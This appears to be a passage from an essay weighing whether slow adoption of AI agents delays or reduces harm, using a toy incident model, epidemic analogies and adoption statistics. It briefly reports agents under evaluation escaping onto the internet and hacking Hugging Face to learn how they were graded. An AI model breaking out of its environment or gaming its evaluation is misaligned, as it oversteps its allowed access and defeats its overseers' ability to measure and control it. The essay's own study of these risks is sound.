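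Critics argue that AI labs face little regulation, know better than anyone how to use AI, and can immediately put their newest models to work on AI research, which would speed up the next models. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even AI that improves itself could not remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. Narayanan also wrote, in introducing his 2026 keynote, that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity of this kind occurs.

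The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and suggests that AI might come to influence the rules that govern it. It also cites $800 million of Defense Department contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Both figures are evidence of demand for AI, but they don't measure how much the AI could do without a person's approval, which is what makes a deployer permissive.

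Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accidents from careless adoption mostly hurt the careless country, so governments have no obvious reason to race. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did, and which fell well short of its potential in many countries because of a backlash over safety. This argument works if the public can see the accidents. It does not cover military AI, which they leave out of the essay because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

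The normal-technology argument leaves out the military. The AI Futures Project calls this exclusion honest, and it is, but the military has no customers and can classify its own accidents. The AI Futures Project also objects that the US military depends on civilian models, so the government might avoid controlling civilian AI for fear of falling behind China.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly rely on resilience to limit harm from deployers whom neither courts nor customers can reach. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their reply to Thompson, cites the response to the early internet's self-spreading worms. That response involved paying people to report flaws, building better browsers and operating systems, and installing fixes sooner, without restricting who could own a computer. Such defences work wherever an attack starts, so they limit the damage a permissive deployer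 can cause. But much of the defence came after the worms had caused billions of dollars of damage.

### Later positions, and the argument about agents

Some later critics have focused on capability instead of deployers. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, only better, and that if it will, it will also take any new jobs it creates. This argument is about where the economy ends up, and whether it is true doesn't depend on anyone deploying agents carelessly.

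On the other side, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) presents remarks from a historians' conference that described generative AI adoption as normal to the point of being boring. That may well be true of most people, but a few could still be reckless. Thompson drew a less reassuring lesson from history. He listed an early period of safety chaos before regulation catches up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining, among the things that are normal for a new technology. On his account, a normal technology can still hurt a lot of people at the start.

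Sarma and colleagues come closest to separating the questions, treating the speed of diffusion and the speed of capability gains as different disagreements. They find the evidence on diffusion mixed. They point out that capabilities could advance quickly inside the labs while the economy barely changed, leaving outsiders with little view of what was coming. They advise governments to base safety and security measures on what AI can do, and workforce measures on observed labour-market effects. If they are right, slow adoption is a reason to delay workforce measures but not safety and security measures.

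Kapoor and colleagues chart opinion on two axes, how seriously people take AI's transformative potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Concern about permissive deployers is hard to place on this chart, because someone can firmly believe that bottlenecks will slow AI's effects on the economy and still expect a careless minority to skip them.

Newman reduces the normal-technology view to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is to stay cautious and keep human supervision. But each deployer makes that choice separately, so a permissive one can remove supervision even if all the others keep it.

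Most of these exchanges are about chatbots or the economy, but Kapoor and Narayanan's September 2026 essay on loss-of-control incidents deals with agents directly. They look for a position between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who have largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. In the best-known case, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was evaluating got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. OpenAI was running the agents itself and no customer had adopted them, so caution among customers could not have delayed the attack.

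## Does slower adoption change when harm starts or how much follows?

The attack on Hugging Face is a single case, so it doesn't show how much the speed of adoption matters in general. A small mathematical model can show what each side has to assume and which assumptions change the answer. Every number in the model is invented, so it cannot predict when real harm will happen.

### The model

Suppose that people start with N₀ agents in use and that the number grows exponentially. After t years there are

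N(t) = N₀·e^(rt)

agents. The growth rate r is the speed of adoption. In the fast case, r = 1, the number of agents multiplies by about 2.7 every year. In the slow case, r = 0.5, it multiplies by about 1.65. Every agent has the same hazard rate h, the chance per year that it causes a harmful incident, and one agent's incident does not make another's more likely.

Together the agents cause h·N₀·e^(rt) incidents a year at time t. Adding these up from the start to year T gives the expected total:

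E(T) = h·N₀·(e^(rT) − 1)/r

If incidents are independent, the chance that none has happened by year T is e^(−E(T)). The median date of the first incident is the date when this chance falls to one half, which happens when E(T) reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. Solving for that date gives:

median first incident = (1/r)·ln(1 + r·ln 2/(h·N₀))

With 1,000 agents that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident in a year, h·N₀ is 0.1, or one incident a decade if no agents are added. In the fast case, the first incident comes at 2.1 years and the total reaches about 2,200 by year 10. In the slow case, the first comes at 3.0 years and the total reaches about 29. Halving the growth rate delays the first incident by 11 months and cuts the ten-year total by a factor of about 75.

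The effects differ so much because the first incident happens early, before the two populations have had long to diverge. After two years the fast population is less than three times the size of the slow one, but after ten it is about 150 times as large.

The 75-fold cut depends, though, on exponential growth lasting the whole decade, which in the fast case turns 1,000 agents into 22 million. Standard adoption models, such as the logistic and Bass curves listed in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025), are S-shaped and level off. If growth stopped at a hundred times the starting number, the fast case would produce about 64 incidents by year 10 and the slow case about 28. After that, both would produce ten a year, and the slow case would stay 36 incidents behind. The dates of the first incident would not change, because both cases reach it before growth stops. So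 if adoption ends up at the same level either way, going slowly mostly postpones harm, unless people use the delay to make agents safer.

### Adding a permissive group

If a fixed number of permissive deployers together also cause one expected incident a year from the first day, the first incident comes at 0.61 years in the fast case and 0.62 in the slow one, a difference of four days. The ten-year totals still differ greatly, with about 2,210 incidents in the fast case and 39 in the slow one.

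The AI Futures Project's point about the most aggressive actors is therefore right about the date of the first incident, as long as the permissive group causes many more incidents at the start than everybody else. Here it causes ten of the first eleven. But the point is wrong about the total in the fast case, where the group causes ten incidents and ordinary users cause more than 2,000.

The group also makes agents appear to get safer. In the fast case, incidents per agent fall about elevenfold over the decade as careful newcomers arrive, although no agent has changed. An accident rate can fall because people are learning, or just because reckless users have become a smaller share of all users.

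### The first severe incident

Most incidents are minor. Suppose that one in 100 is severe, whoever causes it. The first severe incident then comes at 6.4 years if adoption is fast and 11.3 years if it is slow. The permissive group still causes the first incident of any kind within eight months, but slow adoption delays the first severe incident, the kind people worry about most, by almost five years.

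| Share of incidents counted | First one, fast case | First one, slow case | Delay from slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.61 years | 0.62 years | 4 days |
| 1 in 10 | 3.6 years | 4.9 years | 16 months |
| 1 in 100 | 6.4 years | 11.3 years | about 5 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 years | 16.3 years | about 7 years |

If one incident in 100 is severe, there is an even chance that at least one of the first 69 is. The permissive group alone would take 69 years to produce that many. Ordinary users produce most of them, but only once there are very many agents. By the median date, when the total reaches 69, the permissive group has contributed about six incidents in the fast case and about 11 in the slow case.

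For rare harm, the median wait is close to (1/r)·ln(r·ln 2/(h·N₀)), where h is now the hazard of severe incidents only. Halving the growth rate r nearly doubles this wait, because r divides the whole expression. For common harm, the median wait is close to ln 2/(h·N₀), which does not depend on r.

Nuclear power is a real example of waiting times that lengthen with severity. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) analysed 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946. It estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, one at least as costly as Chernobyl within 27 years, and one at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years.

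The five-year delay depends heavily on the assumption that the permissive group's incidents are no more likely to be severe than anyone else's. That is doubtful, because permissive deployers give agents broad access with few checks. If one in ten of the group's incidents were severe, and still one in 100 of everyone else's, the first severe incident would come at 5.2 years in the fast case and 6.4 in the slow one. The delay would shrink to about 15 months. It could shrink further if a permissive deployer ran many agents at once.

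The dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor's readers and their critics depends on what makes an incident severe. If severity is mostly bad luck, it takes a lot of use to produce a severe incident, so slow adoption delays it. But slow adoption by everyone else delays severe incidents much less if severity comes from the access that reckless deployers give their agents.

### Epidemics follow the same formula

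Epidemiologists have a well-tested version of this problem: if an epidemic is growing in one city, when does the first infected traveller reach another? Gautreau, Barrat and Barthélemy (2008), in *Global disease spread*, let the number of infected people grow as e^(λt) and give each of them a small, fixed chance of travelling. The average date of the first arrival is

(1/λ)·(ln(Nλ/w) − γ)

where N is the city's population, w is the number of people who travel per unit of time, and γ is about 0.58. Infected people correspond to agents, and an infected traveller's arrival corresponds to an incident. With the invented numbers for severe incidents, and no permissive group, the formula gives averages of 6.3 and 11.3 years. The medians from the formula for agents are 6.5 and 11.7. Gautreau and colleagues' version holds only when the wait is long compared with the time the epidemic takes to grow,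 so it supports the result for rare harm and has no bearing on common harm.

Their simulations of two cities matched the formula well. Research on real epidemics also shows that reducing the risk from each traveller helps little. Air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40% after the international alert over H1N1 flu in 2009. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues estimated in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1* (2011) that this delayed the first case in other countries by less than three days on average. Even a 90% cut would have delayed it by only about two weeks. Cases in Mexico were growing exponentially, so the delay grew only with the logarithm of the factor by which travel fell.

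Slowing an epidemic delays its spread to new places more than moderate travel cuts do. Caley, Becker and Philp (2007), in *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, found that reducing transmission at the source or cutting travel severely could delay spread between countries by several months under favourable conditions. Screening passengers and cutting travel moderately added only days or weeks. *Effects of Internal Border Control on Spread of Pandemic Influenza* found that halving or doubling travel between cities changed the delay by days, while the results depended heavily on how easily the virus spread.

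The model of agents behaves the same way. At r = 1, making every agent ten times safer delays the first severe incident from ordinary users by 2.3 years, while halving the growth rate delays it by about five years. This is good support for the idea that slow adoption delays rare harm. But these epidemics grow from a few cases, and they have no equivalent of a permissive group that takes risks from the first day.

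### If agents become safer

The model keeps the hazard rate constant, although Rabanser and colleagues' safety results suggest that agents are improving. The effect of slow adoption depends on whether safety improves with time ("learning by waiting") or with use ("learning by doing"), the terms Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) use in *Technology Speed Limits*.

Suppose first that researchers cut the hazard by about 40% a year regardless of how many agents are in use. Leaving out the permissive group, the fast case then has its first incident at 3.0 years and about 29 incidents in ten years, the same as in the original slow case. In the new slow case, safety improves as fast as use grows, so the incident rate stays at 0.1 a year. The first incident comes at 6.9 years, and the expected total for the decade is one.

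Suppose instead that developers learn only from use, so that quadrupling the number of agents halves the hazard. The fast case is unchanged, with the first incident at 3.0 years and about 29 incidents by year 10. In the slow case developers also learn slowly, so the first incident comes at 4.0 years and there are about 4.5 by year 10. Slow adoption still helps, but it delays the first incident by one year instead of nearly four. If the hazard fell faster than use grew, adopting faster would mean fewer incidents.

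Learning from use matters a lot for self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at RAND, compared 500 scenarios for introducing, adopting and improving the cars. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* argues for starting sooner because the cars would then improve faster. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, putting them on the road when they are just better than human drivers, instead of nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. That estimate also counts the harm people would have caused if the machines had not replaced them, which the model of agents leaves out.

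Neither kind of learning delays the permissive group's first incident by much, because there is so little time to learn before it happens. Even the 40% annual improvement, applied to everyone, postpones it by only about six weeks in the fast case.

Learning can also change how bad incidents are. Wheatley and colleagues modelled the number of nuclear accidents each year as a rate per reactor multiplied by the number of reactors, the same structure as h times N. The rate of accidents costing over $20 million fell from the 1970s onwards, and dropped significantly after Chernobyl in 1986, to about 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year. The median cost of these accidents fell from $283 million to $77 million after Three Mile Island in 1979, though this may partly be because the industry reported more small accidents.

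Meanwhile, the worst nuclear accidents became much worse relative to the rest. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage from all 174 accidents. Wheatley and colleagues note that better safety in complex systems tends to suppress small accidents, but often makes extreme ones more frequent or larger. The number of incidents can therefore be a poor measure of harm. If losses from agents followed the distribution they fitted to nuclear accidents, ten times as many incidents would typically cause about 65 times as much damage, because each incident is another chance of an extreme accident. Slow adoption would then reduce total damage by a larger percentage than it reduced the number of incidents.

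### If agents become more dangerous

More capable agents might instead be more hazardous, if people give them more access and leave them alone for longer. Suppose the hazard rises by about 65% a year for every agent, including the permissive group's. If one incident in 100 is severe, the first severe one comes at about 4.5 years in the fast case and 5.8 in the slow one. Slow adoption then delays severe harm by less than a year and a half, rather than almost five years. Growing capability raises the risk each year even if no one else adopts agents, because the few permissive deployers become more dangerous. In the slow case, they account for about half of the risk of severe harm over the first 5.8 years.

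This change helps the critics most, but there is little evidence on how an agent's hazard behaves. Most of that evidence concerns task failures, which usually hurt nobody. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it would take a person. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would then have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord found that this fitted data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about as well as METR's own more complicated curve. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) similarly reports that in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell by a roughly constant proportion with each added step. In the other eight, the success rate followed a threshold or cliff pattern, in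 which strong models succeeded almost every time until the task reached a critical length.

Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that an agent's chance of failing declines as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves behind this conclusion cannot support it. Suppose the agent's chance of failing at each moment is constant within every task but higher on harder tasks. The agent then fails nearly all the long, hard tasks, so its successes on long tasks are nearly all on easy ones. As tasks get longer, average success falls more slowly than it does for any single kind of task, as if the agent became more reliable the longer it worked.

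Running the same task repeatedly can help separate the two explanations, because an agent that succeeds at the same tasks every time is responding to differences between tasks. Zhao analyzed METR's repeated runs this way. For five leading models in an older release of the data, the results counted against a hazard that stays constant or falls. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Even the older result might only mean that human time is a rough measure of difficulty. It is therefore still unclear whether long unattended tasks are riskier per hour than short ones.

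Risk can also rise suddenly. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 296 deepfake incidents, in which people used AI to fake someone's image or voice. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of the tools, they found that the risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, although the raw number of incidents did not surge until 2023. They contrast this with self-driving cars, where a regulator can call a company and stop its fleet. No authority could recall the deepfake tools because anonymous users had copied them thousands of times.

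### If harm needs many agents

Some harms, such as a crash caused by trading agents reacting to each other, might be impossible until many agents interact. If the crash needed a hundred times the starting number of agents, it could not happen before 4.6 years in the fast case or 9.2 years in the slow one. Assuming such a threshold is most favourable to slow adoption, because halving the growth rate doubles the minimum wait, and a small permissive group can't bring the date forward unless it runs enough agents itself.

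In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which agents exchanged messages and traded for 30 days. Some agents were manipulators who promoted an asset with misleading messages. The researchers counted the market as collapsed only if the harmful messages spread widely and prices or liquidity (the ease of buying and selling) came under severe stress. Collapse was rare when there were few manipulators, but became much more likely over a narrow range as their number rose.

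Zhang and colleagues found that a market of 100 agents had an even chance of collapse with about five manipulators (4.7%), while a market of 2,000 had the same chance with about 44 (2.2%). If manipulators made up 3% of each market, the smaller one would probably survive and the larger one would probably collapse. A market could therefore cross the threshold just by growing, even if the share of manipulators stayed the same. But when the number of manipulators was fixed, they did less harm as the market grew.

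This is decent evidence that such thresholds can exist, but the figures are specific to the simulation. Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-offs for collapse themselves, and under one of their three other kinds of manipulation, the market never collapsed in the range they tested. The manipulators were also designed to be hostile, whereas a permissive deployer is usually just careless.

### If agents fail together

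The model also assumes that agents fail independently, which is hard to believe when many of them run on the same underlying AI model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the US Federal Reserve system but give only their own views, calculate the expected harm from one agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", or how far the damage reaches. When many agents share a model, they argue, one fault affects all of them at once, so adding agents does not dilute the risk as adding borrowers dilutes a bank's.

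The timing of a shared fault need not depend on how many agents are in use. Suppose a developer sends out a disastrous update about once every five years. The median time to the first one is 3.5 years, whether adoption is fast or slow. At that point, the update would hit 32 times the starting number of agents under fast adoption, but fewer than six times under slow adoption. Slow adoption would therefore reduce the damage by more than 80% without delaying it.

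Nagaraj and Lee also consider faults that pass from agent to agent. These faults can spread through the whole system if the agents' level of connection is above a certain threshold, and die out below it. Separating agents into groups can keep the system below the threshold but does not help against a fault that all the agents share from the start. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance to guard against such faults. Like the growth rates and hazards here, their numbers are illustrative, and they call fitting them to real data the central open problem.

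### What incident counts can reveal

Published counts of AI incidents do not supply the missing hazard rate. The Stanford AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). The count grew at a rate of about r = 0.44 a year, close to the slow case. But it covers all kinds of AI, and it can rise because people use more AI, because each use becomes more dangerous, or because journalists report a larger share of incidents.

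Abraham and colleagues could separate some of these causes for self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision and the miles they drive. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports, stayed flat. Incidents per million miles drifted down, but the trend could be due to chance (p = 0.27). They concluded that growth in driving explained the incidents better than worsening safety did.

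The news-based count also tracked collisions poorly. It recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the companies reported up to 22 collisions, and the correlation between the two series was only 0.12. AI agents have no equivalent of California's mileage reports, so a count of agent incidents cannot give a value for h until someone also measures how many agents are running, for how long and with what access.

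## How far have AI agents spread, and how unevenly are they used?

Nobody publishes a count of the AI agents now running, so the number N in the model has to be guessed from other figures. Government statisticians count firms that use AI of any kind, so a firm that uses it to transcribe meetings counts the same as one whose agents run its servers. The best evidence on agents themselves comes from AI companies' own records and from the public registries where developers download tools for agents.

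### A quarter of American employers

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks part of a sample of about 1.2 million employers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), 17.3% said yes in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. The share grew at a rate of about r = 0.4 a year, a little below the model's slow case.

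Firms have also adopted AI about as fast as they said they would. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption had kept pace with those plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected an adoption rate of 22% within six months. The rate in late July was 21.8%. Such steady adoption fits the normal-technology view well.

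The level of adoption is less certain than the trend, because it depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and 10% of firms said yes that October. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the rate was 17% within weeks. The new question raised the figure by about as much as the next eleven months of growth did. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a September 2025 chart, based on the old question, that seemed to show AI use falling at large companies. On the new question, their rate rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October. The Bureau has since changed the wording again, to "Super Intelligence", because of an executive order. Only about one business in ten responds, which could bias the result if AI users are more willing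 to answer.

Other surveys give higher figures. The share of UK businesses using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). This finding comes from 3,503 telephone interviews described in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees use AI, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, but that figure apparently comes from customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company, who may well be keener on new software than most businesses.

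### Many firms, little use in each

Most firms that use AI make limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of American firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds use it only to help people with their tasks, and 2% have cut jobs because of it. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026) reports that the share of British firms with ten or more staff that use AI rose from 12% to 35% in three years, but the average adopter uses only 1.6 AI tools.

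Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

The executives' 1.5 hours are about 4% of a 40-hour week, slightly above Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 range of 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The comparison is rough because executives aren't typical workers. Hours are also becoming a worse measure of use as people give agents longer jobs, because an agent can work through the night without taking up anyone's working time.

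Management is unaware of some of this use. In the Census Bureau's data, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, and the two groups did not fully overlap. The AI Futures Project's point that doctors can adopt AI without their institutions seems to apply to workers in the wider economy too.

### Agents beyond trials

In 2025, more organisations seem to have been trying out AI agents than using them at scale. When Technopolis Group surveyed 3,500 British businesses for the government early that year, agents were the least-used kind of AI among businesses that had adopted any, while 85% of adopters used tools for processing language and generating text. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey of nearly 2,000 people from organisations around the world, 23% said their organisation was scaling up an agent in at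 least one part of the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with agents. No more than 10% were scaling one in any single function, such as IT or marketing. McKinsey's figures are from the middle of 2025 and are probably too low now.

The best evidence on large companies comes from their reports to investors. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) extracted every passage about AI from the annual reports of America's largest listed companies and had a language model score each company from 1 (no evidence of use) to 5 (AI at the core of strategy and operations). In 2025, 11% scored 5, and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected a financial return. In 2022, only 5% scored 4 or 5. Technology firms made up two thirds of the most advanced group. Annual reports should contain less hype than press releases because the law forbids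 companies to mislead investors, but the scores cover all kinds of AI and don't measure how much freedom an agent has.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% of those who deploy agents typically let them take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. The median deployer therefore appears cautious, but about a third let their agents go further.

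### Agents that change things

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, measured what agents can do by collecting 177,436 of their tools from public repositories. The tools were created between November 2024 and February 2026 and published in the Model Context Protocol, a standard format that many developers use. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that help with reasoning and tools that act, by editing files, clicking on web pages or moving money. Human experts agreed with about 80% of its classifications.

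Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. The growth came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads.

Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads of the packages that contain them. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Finance is the exception, with far more action tools than expected for such high-stakes work. The number of published packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

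Monthly downloads of all these packages rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026. If the number of agents grew at that rate, r would be about 4.8, nearly five times the model's fast case and twelve times the rate for American firms. That surely overstates the growth in agents, because the format was only two months old at the start and some developers were switching to it from other methods. Downloads also include repeat installations, and a programmer who sets up a new virtual computer every day may install the same tool every day. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are piloting. Even so, the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of firms using AI, since a firm already counted as a user can go from one agent to a thousand without changing the Census Bureau's figure.

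### How long people leave an agent alone

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, to measure how long the agent works after each instruction before it stops. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median barely moved in that time, so tracking only typical use would have missed the change.

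Claude Code normally asks the user's permission for many of its actions, but users can switch this off. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with many hundreds of sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. This counts against the hope that experience makes deployers more careful, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which may be safer than clicking "yes" without reading, as long as they keep watching.

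The researchers also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The researchers used a model to classify each action from limited context, so they could not tell whether a person was really checking. Some of the riskiest-looking actions may have been tests.

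### The typical user and the extreme one

| Measure | Typical | Top | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI, October 2026 | 23.3% of firms with 1 to 4 employees | 40.7% of firms with 250 or more | Willison |
| Firms with a job advert mentioning AI, end of 2025 | Almost 6% of all firms | Half of the 1% of firms with the most adverts | Indeed Hiring Lab |
| Use of Claude per working-age person, August 2025 | 1 (the expected level) | 7 (Israel) | Appel and colleagues |
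| Time Claude Code works before stopping, January 2026 | 45 seconds (median) | Over 45 minutes (longest 0.1%) | Anthropic |

Large firms are less than twice as likely as the smallest to use AI at all, but the longest one in a thousand Claude Code runs last sixty times as long as the median run. The second gap is larger partly because one in a thousand is a more extreme group than all large firms. It also reflects real differences in how much AI is used, which affect the hazard but don't show up in adoption rates because those count only whether a firm uses AI.

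The country figures come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* by Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), who also found big differences in how people use the same model. Businesses that connected Claude to their own software handed it a task to complete in 77% of uses, compared with about half for people using the Claude chatbot.

### Does use lag capability?

Capability has grown faster than the Census Bureau's adoption rate. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid people to do, such as design or data work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Over roughly the same period,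 the share of American firms using any AI rose from 17% to 25%.

The percentages measure different things, and comparing them somewhat exaggerates the lag. Anthropic's table lists about 21% for both its own previous model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so about half of the final score came from one release in November, and no organisation could have rearranged its work around that model yet. A model that scores 41.3% also fails on most projects, so clients would still have to check all its work.

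Software is a better test, because programmers adopted agents early. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Narayanan's estimate that coding and debugging make up about a third of an engineer's work roughly predicts this gap. If engineers do that third 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the time per release falls to 2/3 + 1/(3 × 2.8), or 79% of what it was, and releases rise by 27%. The close match is partly luck, since 180% is the top of a range and activity is only a rough measure of speed. But it is good evidence that the rest of the job limits the benefits.

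Other firms have got more out of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. A proposed change is not a finished product, but the study suggests that determined managers can shorten the lag.

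The slower growth in releases offers limited reassurance about harm, because a coding agent can delete a database or leak a password while it works, before anyone releases its code. The risk of such accidents should grow with the 180% increase in activity, while the benefits to customers grow at most with the 30% increase in releases. Review before release protects customers from bad code, but it doesn't protect the developer's own systems from the agent.

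Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for daily use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models is out of date. In August 2025, days after OpenAI launched GPT-5, which switches to longer reasoning automatically, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that daily use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Millions of people changed how they used AI within days, without deciding to, because the company had changed the default. A company could give a chatbot's existing users an agent in the same way, and people's slowness to change their habits would then offer much less protection than it did in 2024.

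### Personal agents

Consumers have adopted personal agents far faster than firms have adopted business ones. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the autumn of 2026. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, nearly 3% of the two countries' population, had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's connected accounts. OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month in December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

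Meta has not said how many of the 10 million people with accounts trust the agent with a bank card. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), the AI researcher Lambert describes taking a few weeks off for his wedding, during which he used AI only for searches and creative work such as the seating chart. He calls AI a rounding error in everyday life and thinks its diffusion might take fifty years. This is one person's impression, but it is compatible with the figures for Muse, since 97% of people had not signed up.

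The 3% matter more for the timing of harm, though, because none of them needed an employer's approval and few will have a colleague to check what the agent does.

### Consequential tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor found in April 2025 that adoption in consequential tasks was slow. Whether that is still true depends on the field. Programmers have adopted agents quickly and let them act, and some of the software they build runs hospitals and banks. Adoption in payments is at an earlier stage. The number of tools is growing very fast, but tools for finance, business management and customer service together account for only about 5% of downloads.

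Medicine still looks much as the essay described it. Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions. Health care and social assistance businesses use AI slightly more than the average American firm (27.6% against 24.6% in early October 2026), but Kent Applied shows their lead narrowing over the year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 14% of retail businesses used AI in May, against 34% in finance and insurance.

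The prediction that most organisations would hold back from consequential uses has therefore held up reasonably well outside software. It is less well supported than in 2025, because of the payment tools and because Stein's data come from public repositories. A bank that builds tools for its own agents has no reason to publish them, so the actual number of high-stakes tools must be larger.

### What the figures cannot show about permissive deployers

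Surveys are poor at detecting rare behaviour. If the British interviewers had asked all 3,503 businesses whether they gave an agent unrestricted access to their systems, and every one had truthfully said no, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 3,503 by a standard statistical rule. That is just under 0.1%, or about 860 firms in an economy with a million businesses. The interviewers did not ask the question in that form, and a firm might not know that an agent had such access, since an employee could have granted it without telling anyone.

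Company records capture rare behaviour better, but they leave out its context. Anthropic can count the sessions in which users let Claude Code act without asking, but that count combines harmless sessions in a sealed test environment with risky ones on a computer that holds the firm's passwords. How much people use AI is also a weak guide to how freely they let it act. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with lower Claude use are more likely to hand over complete tasks, after adjusting for differences in the tasks. Among Claude Code users, however, experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do.

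These figures leave out many of the people and companies most likely to run agents with few restrictions. The Census Bureau surveys only businesses that have employees, so it misses anyone running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, at home. None of the figures cover the agents that AI companies run on their own systems, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

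## Who was running the agents in the first serious incidents?

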